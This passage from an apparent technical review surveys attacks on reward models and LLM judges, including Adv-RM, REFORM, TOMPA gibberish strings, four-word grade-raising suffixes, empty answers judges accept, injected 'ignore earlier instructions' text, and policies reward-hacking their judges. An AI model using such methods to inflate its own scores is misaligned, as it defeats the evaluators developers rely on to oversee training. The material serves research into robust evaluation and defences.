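| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.35 |

Going from two models to ten lowers the bound by only about 14%, and it never falls below 2.35, however many models are used. Disagreement rises down the table while the average score becomes more accurate, so a developer who treated high disagreement as a warning would draw the wrong conclusion.

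Choosing models that differ more should help, since they are likely to share fewer errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward-model training begins. The two models in the simulated Adv-RM experiment differed only in the order of their data. The attack on the Skywork model paired a Gemma backbone with a Llama one, which gave it a better chance of exposing faults specific to the target.

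Every available reward model may still share some faults, and finding them requires an outside check on quality. Afrin and Shihab warn that a single imperfect check isn't enough to measure these faults, because its mistakes look exactly like errors that all the reward models share. They suggest combining two checks of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss shared faults. They used human raters, but the raters saw only responses the attacks had produced, so their ratings can't show how many faults the attacks missed.

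### Retraining on the attacks

Adv-RM is mainly intended to improve reward models. Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful adversarial response with an ordinary response that had scored above average on the target model, labelled the adversarial one as rejected, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

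Nobody checks the labels on these pairs, which saves money and does little harm when almost every attack is worse than the ordinary response. But if the rates for the two large Nemotron models applied, about a fifth of the new pairs would have no clear quality difference or the wrong label.

Bukharin and colleagues trained 8B policies against 8B reward models built with and without the extra pairs. With the reward model that used the extra pairs, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Training with Adv-RM was also more stable than training with the average score of several reward models, or with that average minus their disagreement. The strongest alternative was RRM, which adds pairs that compare a response with one written for a different prompt. RRM needs no attacker, but it was less stable than Adv-RM.

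In the simulated setting, the best policy from the run was only slightly better than the best from conventional training. Most of the benefit came later, when the conventional policy's real quality fell and the other policy's did not. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little. In practice, knowing when to stop requires a reliable measure of real quality, and developers use reward models largely because such measures are expensive.

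Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, with a RewardBench score of 83.3 before and 84.0 after. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting because the attacks resemble one another.

The computing cost roughly triples. A reward model took 4 hours on 8 GPUs, and training either a policy or an attack generator took 12 hours on 16 GPUs:

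conventional training = 32 + 192 = 224 GPU-hours

with two rounds of Adv-RM = 32 + 2 × (192 + 32) + 192 = 672 GPU-hours

The two attack generators account for 384 of the 448 extra hours, so a method that finds failures in fewer hours would remove most of the increase.

The attack's failure after two rounds is limited evidence of robustness. It could mean that the reward model has few faults left, or that the second model shares the remaining faults, so Adv-RM can't find them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem in methods that keep updating a policy and its evaluator against each other. The two can settle on shared errors unless something outside the loop, such as fresh preference data, corrects them. Bukharin and colleagues also didn't test the retrained models against standard attacks such as HotFlip, as Tamber and colleagues point out,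 so it is unclear whether the protection extends beyond Adv-RM's own attacks.

### REFORM: letting the reward model steer the writing

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM, which uses the target reward model's scores to choose each word as an existing policy writes. This avoids training a new generator for every target.

To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a misaligned policy, which they train on preference data with the labels reversed so that it tends to write responses of the rejected kind. At each position, REFORM takes the policy's five most likely next tokens, adds each one in turn to the response so far, and scores the results with the reward model. It keeps the token with the highest value of

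score + α · log(probability of the token)

where α sets how much fluency counts. With an illustrative α of 0.5, three of the candidates might compare like this:

| Token | Probability | Score | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

REFORM picks token B. Token C has a higher score, but its probability under the policy is too low. The method then moves to the next position. The scores are only a rough guide, because the reward model was trained on complete responses but is scoring unfinished ones.

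The same procedure can find good responses with low scores by starting from a normally trained policy and picking the token that lowers the score most. The fluency term then needs a minus sign, as in the paper's workshop version. Another version has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.

Like Adv-RM, REFORM needs no gradients. It scores five candidates per token, so a 200-token response takes 1,000 scorings, far fewer than a long beam search. REFORM doesn't need the second reward model that Adv-RM uses. But Adv-RM can work from prompts alone, while REFORM needs labelled preference pairs, because it counts a response as a failure only if a bad variant outscores the chosen response or a good variant scores below the rejected one. REFORM also needs token probabilities from the misaligned policy, or from an ordinary policy steered into the same behaviour.

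REFORM relies on the misaligned policy for evidence that a response is bad, whereas Adv-RM relies on a second reward model. REFORM can therefore find a failure even when many reward models share the error behind it, as long as the policy really does write bad responses.

### How well REFORM finds overrated responses

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two safety preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and PKU Beavertails, mainly with reward models built on Mistral 7B. They compared it with random rewriting and with prompting a language model to change particular attributes of a response. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the variants were still as harmful or harmless as the originals.

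REFORM was clearly better than the alternatives at finding good responses with low scores. At finding bad responses with high scores, which an attacker exploits, it was only about as good as the simpler methods and missed many of them. Considering ten or more tokens at each position instead of five uncovered more of these failures but made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the number at five to keep meaningless text out of the training data, which also prevents REFORM from finding attacks without readable text, such as those of Zhang and colleagues.

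In one published example, a user asks how to obtain and share someone's personal data illegally. Both responses in the dataset comply; the chosen one scores 3.4 and the rejected one 2.8. REFORM's variant also complies, in badly misspelled English, and scores 6.0. The higher score is clearly wrong, since the misspellings make the answer no safer and much harder to read.

An example of the opposite kind is less convincing. The prompt asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank, and again both responses in the dataset comply. REFORM produced a garbled refusal that scored −1.2, below the rejected response at 2.1. Pathmanathan and Huang count this as an error because the refusal is harmless. But the dataset's chosen response is also harmful, so the low score may partly reflect the labels the model was trained on.

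### What retraining with REFORM changed

Pathmanathan and Huang repaired a reward model by first selecting the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already ranked correctly by the widest margin. They cite earlier work in which such pairs had the most influence on training. They generated a good and a bad variant for each pair, kept those that reversed the ranking, and trained a new model from scratch on the original and added data.

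The reported sizes don't quite fit this description. The Helpful–Harmless data grew 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. That is two variants for every selected pair, which would mean every variant reversed the ranking. The discovery tests make this unlikely for the bad variants, so the variants may have been counted before filtering. Either way, the method adds much less data than RRM, which expanded the same dataset to 340,296 pairs.

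On Beavertails, retraining the model from scratch lowered its accuracy on the test pairs only from 68.8% to 67.0%. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the original model further on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. On the Helpful–Harmless data, accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.7%, a difference of three pairs out of 512.

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang rewrote test examples to be more verbose, or to capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy dropped. They report an average improvement of 35% to 45% in the workshop version, which also covers a larger reward model based on Qwen 2.5 14B. The retrained models did slightly worse on capitalised words. The test alters the chosen response and checks whether it still outscores the rejected one, so it measures how often a good response loses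 its high score and gives little evidence about whether a bad response can gain one.

The published examples suggest that retraining can overcorrect. In one of them, repeating the harmful words throughout the text cut the original model's score from 3.3 to −8.4. If the unclear column headings mean what they seem to, the same change raised the retrained model's score from 3.4 to 8.8, so an attacker could now exploit pointless repetition that the original model penalized.

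Pathmanathan and Huang address the concern that such a model might teach a policy to write odd text. They argue that the KL penalty, or the policy itself in best-of-N selection, keeps odd text out of the responses. Their tests support this so far, since policies trained with the new reward models stayed about as readable as before and were slightly less harmful. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped the reinforcement learning run early, and a longer run would give the policy more opportunity to exploit the fault. Kwa and colleagues' experiment with the word "the" showed that a policy can move towards repetitive text in small steps when each step earns a higher score.

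## Gibberish that outscores GPT-5 answers

Adv-RM and REFORM find mostly readable attacks because language models rarely write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues overcame this limitation with the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which trains an ordinary language model to attack a reward model with gibberish. The attacker needs only the reward model's scores.

### How a fixed mapping turns sentences into gibberish

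A language model handles every token as a number, and a tokenizer converts between text and these numbers. In TOMPA, the attack model reads a prompt and writes a response. A fixed mapping then turns each token of the response into another token, and the reward model scores the result.

Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. The identity mapping leaves the numbers alone but passes them to a reward model with a different tokenizer, in which the same numbers stand for different tokens. The random permutation is for two models that share a tokenizer. It shuffles the vocabulary once, so that each number always turns into the same other number. With an invented vocabulary, the two mappings might work like this:

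| Attack model writes | Number | Identity mapping gives | Permuted number | Permutation gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | ing | 9 | blue |
| cat | 12 | ); | 3 | # |
| sat | 7 | qu | 14 | ly |

The reward model would score "ing);qu" under the first mapping and "blue#ly" under the second. The mapping has to stay fixed so that the attack model can learn which of its own words raise the score. If "cat" turned into something different each time, the attack model couldn't learn anything from the scores.

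Without a mapping, the attack model would almost never sample a long piece of gibberish, so reinforcement learning would have none to reinforce. The mapping turns the fluent sentences that the model easily writes into gibberish, so training starts with samples of it.

Two tokenizers rarely have vocabularies of the same size, which complicates the identity mapping. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* lists a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, while a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 128,256 for a Llama 3.1 model. About 23,400 Qwen numbers, or about 15% of its vocabulary, therefore have no counterpart in Llama. The usual remedy is clamping, which turns them all into Llama's last valid number. That number belongs to a special token that the developers reserved for future use and that ordinary text doesn't contain.

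### How the scores train the attack model

Zhang and colleagues trained the attack model with GRPO, the algorithm that Tiwari and colleagues used on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the attack model writes a group of responses. GRPO turns the score r_i of each one into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose three responses score 30, 34 and 38. The average is 34 and the standard deviation is about 3.27, so the advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The update raises the probability of every token in the third response, lowers it for every token in the first, and does not push the second either way. Limiting how far one update can change a probability keeps training stable.

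Scores of −20, −16 and −12 would produce the same advantages of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so GRPO can start from terrible text and improve it as long as some responses in the group score higher than others. Scores of 33.9, 34.0 and 34.1 would also produce these advantages, so the training signal doesn't fade as the differences shrink. This helps an attacker keep raising the score long after it has passed that of any real answer.

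GRPO often includes a KL penalty, but Zhang and colleagues left it out. The penalty would do little here, because fluent output from the attack model doesn't make the mapped text more fluent.

### Results on the Llama-based reward model

The training prompts were 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the test, the attack model wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for the diversity of a model's answers. An attack succeeded if its score was above that of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2:

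| Response | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% |

About 781 of the 800 responses succeeded with the identity mapping, and all 800 succeeded with the permutation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26.3 points in the reward model's scores corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

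It is harder to say why the permutation did better. One mapping needs an attack model whose tokenizer differs from the reward model's, and the other needs an attack model with the same tokenizer, so the 10-point gap could come from the attack model as much as from the mapping.

The random-token control shows that unfamiliar text scores low by default, but also that random sampling is a poor way to measure the danger. For each prompt, the best of eight random sequences averaged −2.33, only 1.09 points above the overall average. In a normal distribution, the best of eight is typically 1.42 standard deviations above the average, so the standard deviation here is roughly 0.8, and GPT-5's average would be about 27 standard deviations away. A test for heavy-tailed error based on random sequences, like one of those that Kwa and colleagues ran on other models, would probably have found nothing alarming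 in this reward model.

Early in training, the attack model's mapped responses scored about −17, far worse than uniformly random tokens, possibly because ordinary prose repeats a few words often, so the mapped text repeats a few odd tokens. Their average score rose slowly for the first 500 steps, then quickly, and passed GPT-5's within 1,500 steps.

By the end, the attack model produced only a narrow range of outputs. On the Llama-based model, the identity mapping produced mostly reserved special tokens with short fragments of text between them. If the mapping clamped numbers as described above, that would help explain why the reserved tokens were so easy to find. The eight responses to each prompt also had similar scores, with the best averaging 35.01 and all eight averaging 33.64. Since the test prompts were new to the attack model, an attacker could probably save one successful output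 and reuse it on many prompts.

A reward model built on Qwen3-8B was just as easy to fool. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 8.12, and the identity mapping outscored them about 98% of the time. This time the winning text mixed repeated fragments from several languages with pieces of program code. So the weakness doesn't depend on Llama's reserved tokens, although each reward model had its own high-scoring strings.

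### Why the score jumps near the end

The attack outputs ran to 2,048 tokens, the maximum. To test whether the length mattered, Zhang and colleagues truncated them at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated text. Below 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave low or negative scores. The Llama-based model gave about 7 at 1,792 tokens and more than 30 at the full length, so the last eighth of the text added over 23 points.

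Zhang and colleagues infer that the reward models' failure depends on length. Length alone can't be the cause, because the random sequences were also 2,048 tokens long and scored below zero. The ending may matter more than the length. Training rewarded only the complete response, and cutting 256 tokens from the end also changes the token from which the reward head computes the score. Removing the same number of tokens from the middle would distinguish between the two explanations.

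A developer could have blocked these strings by scoring only responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but this is weak protection because an attacker could train under that limit from the start.

### What an attacker needs

Anyone with a reward model's weights can compute its scores, so a white-box attacker can run TOMPA and then try to improve on the result with gradients. TOMPA's results are therefore a lower bound on what is possible against an open-weight reward model such as this one. Keeping a reward model's weights private helps only if the developer also hides its scores or limits how many an outsider can read. The attack needs many thousands of scores over 1,500 training steps.

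An attacker who can submit only text faces a further problem, because TOMPA's mapping produces token numbers, and converting these to text and back may not return the same numbers. For example, if the attack puts the tokens "un" and "der" next to each other, the tokenizer may read them as the single token "under". Whether reserved tokens survive the conversion depends on the software. Willison's 2024 blog post *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* passes on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that many tokenizers turn the written name of a special token back into the token itself. A setting in the widely used Transformers library prevents this by splitting the name into ordinary tokens. With that setting on, the strings found against the Llama-based model would reach it in a different form and might no longer score as highly.

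### Would an ordinary policy get there?

TOMPA doesn't show that normal training ends in gibberish. An ordinary policy has no mapping between its text and the reward model, and usually has a KL penalty. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out, software often charges this penalty token by token:

penalty at token t ≈ β · (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the starting model)

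Suppose the policy's normal answers score 17.48, like GPT-5's. Writing a 2,048-token string that scores 43.78 instead would gain it 26.3 points. If the string consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, a policy that always writes it incurs a KL divergence of about 11.76 nats per token, or 24,088 in total. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 1,204 points, which far outweighs the gain, as it did for the ACG string.

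Repetitive gibberish is far cheaper. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text recognition, describes how a phrase becomes more probable each time a language model repeats it. Suppose the string is a random phrase of 20 tokens, repeated to the end, and that after the first occurrence each token costs only 0.1 nats:

first occurrence = 20 × 11.76 ≈ 235 nats

repetitions = 2,028 × 0.1 ≈ 203 nats

penalty = 0.05 × 438 ≈ 21.9 points

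This is less than the gain of 26.3, so the policy's net reward would still increase. The 0.1 is illustrative, and TOMPA's outputs may repeat less exactly than the example does. But the example shows that a KL penalty of ordinary strength doesn't necessarily outweigh the reward gained from repetitive gibberish.

The policy would still have to find the string. The chance of sampling a particular random 20-token phrase is about 1 in 10¹⁰², so the policy would have to reach it in small steps that each raise the score. TOMPA's results give some reason to doubt that such a path exists. Its mapped text started at −17 and its shortened outputs scored poorly, whereas a policy in normal training starts with readable answers that score well. That policy would probably have to pass through worse-scoring text first, and GRPO would push it back. The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained without a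 mapping exploited their reward models in natural text, and those failures are more relevant than TOMPA's to a developer worried about ordinary training. But if a developer accepts text from strangers, as in data filtering, a string's low probability under the starting model offers no protection unless the developer checks that probability.

### Filtering out unreadable text

One such check is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

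perplexity = e^(average of −log-probability per token)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of the filter on GCG's attacks on chatbots. The first rejected a prompt if its overall perplexity was above a threshold. The second split the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejected it if any window's perplexity was too high. Both caught almost every attack.

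The overall average could easily miss repetitive gibberish. The repeated phrase in the example above has a total surprisal of 438 nats over 2,048 tokens, a perplexity of about 1.2, which is lower than that of almost any normal text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found this effect in attacks on search systems, where repeating a malicious text pushed its perplexity below that of clean documents. The windowed filter should do better, because the first occurrence of the phrase fills two windows with almost pure noise. It should also catch a burst of gibberish in the middle of a long response, which Adv-RM found to be a weakness of Nvidia's 70B reward model.

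Adding a repetition check and a ban on reserved tokens to the windowed filter would probably stop most of the strings that Zhang and colleagues describe, but it would also reject some good text. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the plain filter rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts and the windowed one about 9%. Losing a few candidates matters little in best-of-N selection, because others remain. In reinforcement learning, penalizing every flagged response could train the policy to avoid unusual but correct text, such as code or formulas.

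An attacker can also optimise against the filter. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the objective of GCG, the attack learned to pass the plain filter almost every time. Only 20% of the strings passed the windowed filter, and by then they worked no better than the harmful request alone. That result depends on the weak search methods of the time, and a trained attack model may be able to pass the filter and still be effective. *GenBreak* (2025) shows a learned filter failing under optimisation. It used a gibberish classifier as a penalty while training a language model to attack image generators, but the classifier missed gibberish made with punctuation, and the project had to add rules by hand.

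Even a perfect gibberish filter would miss readable attacks, such as most of Adv-RM's. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), unaltered harmful requests had perplexities of about 6 to 320. Most GCG attacks were above 6,000, but attacks from AutoDAN, which writes readable text, ranged from 12 to 270, so no perplexity threshold could separate them from the unaltered requests.

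## How generative judges fare under attack

Researchers have fooled generative judges with four English words, with a single punctuation mark and with an invented usage policy. Most of this text is readable, unlike the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers.

There is still little research on attacks against generative judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863 screened, and only some of the 45 concern attacks on judges. The survey includes few preprints, so it may miss recent work. It distinguishes absolute grading, in which the judge grades one response on its own, from pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two. An attacker has to solve a different problem in each case.

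### Short phrases that raise any grade

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for phrases that would raise the grade of any text when added to the end. Their judge was FlanT5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They prompted it to assess summaries and dialogue responses without training it for the task. For absolute grades, they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

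grade = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 5·P(5)

If the judge gives a grade of 3 a probability of 0.6 and a grade of 4 a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is a score of 3.4. This average can change even when the most likely grade stays the same, so an attacker can use it to find words that raise the score slightly.

The search went through an English word list, added the word that raised the average grade most, and then looked for the next word in the same way. It needed the judge's probabilities but no gradients. Raina and colleagues also tried GCG, the gradient-guided search, and found it less effective. They learned each phrase on 40 summaries or 24 dialogue responses and tested it on passages that the search had not used. Four words had these effects:

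| Quality judged | Absolute grade before | Absolute grade after | Pairwise before | Pairwise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The pairwise figures are the average probability, in percent, that the judge prefers the text with the phrase, so 50 means no effect. Raina and colleagues measured success by the average rank of an attacked text among the unattacked texts for the same passage. Adding a four-word phrase moved nearly every text to first place under absolute grading, but improved the ranks only slightly under pairwise comparison.

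They explain the difference by what the phrase has to do. To raise an absolute grade, it only has to create unfamiliar text that the judge happens to be likely to grade highly. In a comparison, the judge also reads an ordinary text, and the phrase has to make the judge prefer the text containing it, whatever the ordinary text contains.

The judging format probably does matter, at least against a fixed phrase that has to work on every text. The absolute judge was less accurate on the overall quality of summaries, which could explain why its grades rose more under attack. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.25, against 0.55 for the pairwise judge. But on dialogue continuity the correlations were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44, and the absolute grade still rose far more.

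Raina and colleagues then tried the absolute-grading phrases on three other judges, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, which they had not used to find the phrases. The phrases for dialogue continuity worked on all three. Those for overall quality transferred less well to the more powerful judges, and the summary phrases had mixed results. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because the later words of longer phrases exploited quirks of FlanT5-xl.

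They also tested a perplexity filter on an equal mix of clean and attacked texts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attacks with the share of attacks that the filter catches, ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text in this mix would score 0.67, so at the lower end the filter did little better than that. Four ordinary words at the end of a long summary barely change its average perplexity.

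### Empty answers that judges accept as correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that read a question, a reference answer and a response, then reply yes or no to whether the response matches the reference. Having the right answer should make these judges harder to fool. Developers use them to supply the reward when a policy trains on questions whose answers a simple program can't check.

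The problem appeared in one such training run, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On a separate set of 5,000 questions, 94% of its responses were the same short heading, of the kind used above a worked answer. Nearly all the rest were single sentences introducing a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Tiwari and colleagues saw a process reward model give a perfect score to the same kind of sentence, so the fault isn't specific to judges that answer in text.

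Zhao and colleagues then tried ten content-free responses on about 18,000 questions from five test sets. Four of the ten were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers that announce a solution without giving one. Using them requires no access to the judge. The measure of success is the false-positive rate, the share of questions on which the judge accepts the empty response:

| Judge | Average over all tests | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
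|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models. The last column matters more to an attacker, who can choose the response that works best. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. o1 accepted 17.6% of the empty responses to school arithmetic problems but only 0.4% of those to AIME competition problems, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% for school arithmetic and 28.2% for AIME. The prompt told these judges to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so accepting these responses also violated an explicit instruction.

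Larger judges weren't safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its agreement with GPT-4o was barely better than chance, so it was useless as a judge. The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. If so, hiding the question from the judge should reduce false positives. For the 72B model, hiding it cut the false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge can't solve a question it can't see, so something else must cause many of the errors on that set.

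Asking a judge to reason before its verdict had no consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues prompted four of the models to think step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72B Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B one. On AIME problems, the rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 82% to about 8%. These were ordinary chat models, so the results are weak evidence about models trained to reason.

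### How far retraining lowered the rate

Zhao and colleagues built a more robust judge, Master-RM, by adding 20,000 negative examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They made sure none of the ten test responses appeared among these examples. The 7B version of Master-RM had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on average and 2.9% at most. The 32B version's rates were 0.8% and 5.4%.

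The 7B version averaged 0.1%, down from 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from, but most of that drop came from ordinary training rather than the new examples. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, started from the same model and used the same 160,000 graded responses without the extra 20,000, and it averaged 1.1%. Adding the extra examples lowered the average from 1.1% to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Nearly all of this improvement came on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four test sets, Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or below.

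The extra examples did no clear harm to normal judging. On 500 responses that five of the researchers had graded by hand, agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for the 7B Master-RM and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Specialised training doesn't guarantee this kind of resistance. General-Verifier, another judge trained to compare answers with references, had an average acceptance rate of 9.7% but accepted one of the openers on 87% of AIME problems.

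The low rates for Master-RM apply to ten fixed responses. To see whether more were easy to find, Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones closely resembling three of the openers. The six they tried all fooled GPT-4o on some questions, and one did so on half of the school arithmetic problems, so a developer can't solve the problem by blocking a list of known strings. Zhao and colleagues did not run this search against Master-RM. A policy in training would be a harder test still, because its responses would keep changing until they exploited whatever faults remained.

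### Attacks written as instructions

A generative judge reads its instructions and the response as one continuous text, so an attacker can put further instructions inside the response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared many such attacks in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models in its latest version.

Eight of the attacks need no access to the judge. Most of these insert fixed text into a response, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake end to the judge's task or a made-up line of reasoning that favours the response. One combines several of these tricks, and another submits an empty response.

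The other seven search for an effective text, and the access they need varies. Three use the judge's verdicts as feedback, and a fourth uses its output probabilities. Two optimise the text on a model whose weights the attacker holds, which may differ from the judge under attack. The last is the word-by-word search of Raina and colleagues.

The tests cover eight tasks in translation, summarisation, programming, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. For each item, Li and colleagues had a small chatbot write a deliberately poor answer, checked by hand that it was poor, and then applied the attack to it. Under pairwise comparison, an attack succeeds if the judge prefers the poor answer to the reference answer. Under absolute grading, it succeeds if the grade rises at all, and a separate measure gives the size of the rise.

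The combined attack was the strongest and transferred best between judges, although it needs no feedback from the judge it targets. No family of judges was consistently robust. Attacks had the lowest average success rate against JudgeLM-13B, a model trained to judge, but they raised GPT-4o's grades the least on average. These two measures can rank judges differently. For example, if an attack raises one judge's grades by 5 points on 10% of answers and another's by half a point on 40%, it succeeds less often against the first judge but raises the second judge's grades less on average. Models designed for reasoning had no consistent advantage.

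How well a judge resisted attack depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. All the templates that Li and colleagues tested were clear and well organised, yet some were much easier to attack than others. By searching over the template's components, they found a version that resisted several attacks better than the existing ones did. It is unclear how long such an advantage lasts, because an attacker who can query the judge can also search for attacks that work on the new template.

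None of the eight defences was best on every measure. Retokenisation, which splits the text into different tokens before the judge reads it, blocked the most attacks but made normal judging substantially worse. Asking a language model whether a response contained an attack better balanced blocking attacks with preserving normal judging, but needed one more model call per response.

Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud through its public interface. The standard attacks had little effect, but optimised text with a long suffix raised the judge's scores substantially. Testing with only the standard attacks would have missed this weakness.

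### Policies trained against judges that reason

Tests with fixed phrases and templates reveal little about the attacks a policy finds when it trains against a judge for days. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with non-reasoning judges, which output a grade from 0 to 9 immediately, and reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first.

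The gold judgement came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to high. It graded the responses on which the smaller judges trained, and later it graded the policies. All the smaller judges started from Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold judge's grade. The reasoning judges learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, a process known as distillation, and then went through a round of reinforcement learning. In that round, the reward for a predicted grade ŝ when the gold grade was s was

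(81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

An exact match earned 1, a miss by two points earned 77/81 (about 0.95), and an unusable output earned −1. Liu and colleagues found that in this round the judges mainly learned to finish their output in the right format.

Three small chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then served as policies and trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen. The reward was the judge's expected grade, calculated in the same way as Raina and colleagues' absolute grades. Each policy therefore had score-only access to its training judge and no access to gpt-oss-120b. Attacking a judge this way takes a lot of compute. A full run with a reasoning judge used 64 data-centre GPUs for about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours.

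Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum grade from its training judge. The gold judge's grades depended on which judge had done the training:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold grades late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, without distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
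| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | High |

The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha for ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement did not predict the gold grades of the trained policies. The judge with the highest agreement, which used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b itself, produced policies that the gold judge graded poorly. The distilled 4B judge had lower agreement than either of the 14B judges, but its policies earned high gold grades.

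Gold grades for policies trained against the non-reasoning judges rose and then collapsed, the familiar pattern of reward hacking. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In a test with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

With the distilled reasoning judges, the policies' gold grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B judge whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and the policies trained with the 982-token version got the best gold grades. The 1.7B reasoning judge was apparently too weak, because its policies' gold grades also declined in the end.

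### How an 8B policy deceived much larger judges

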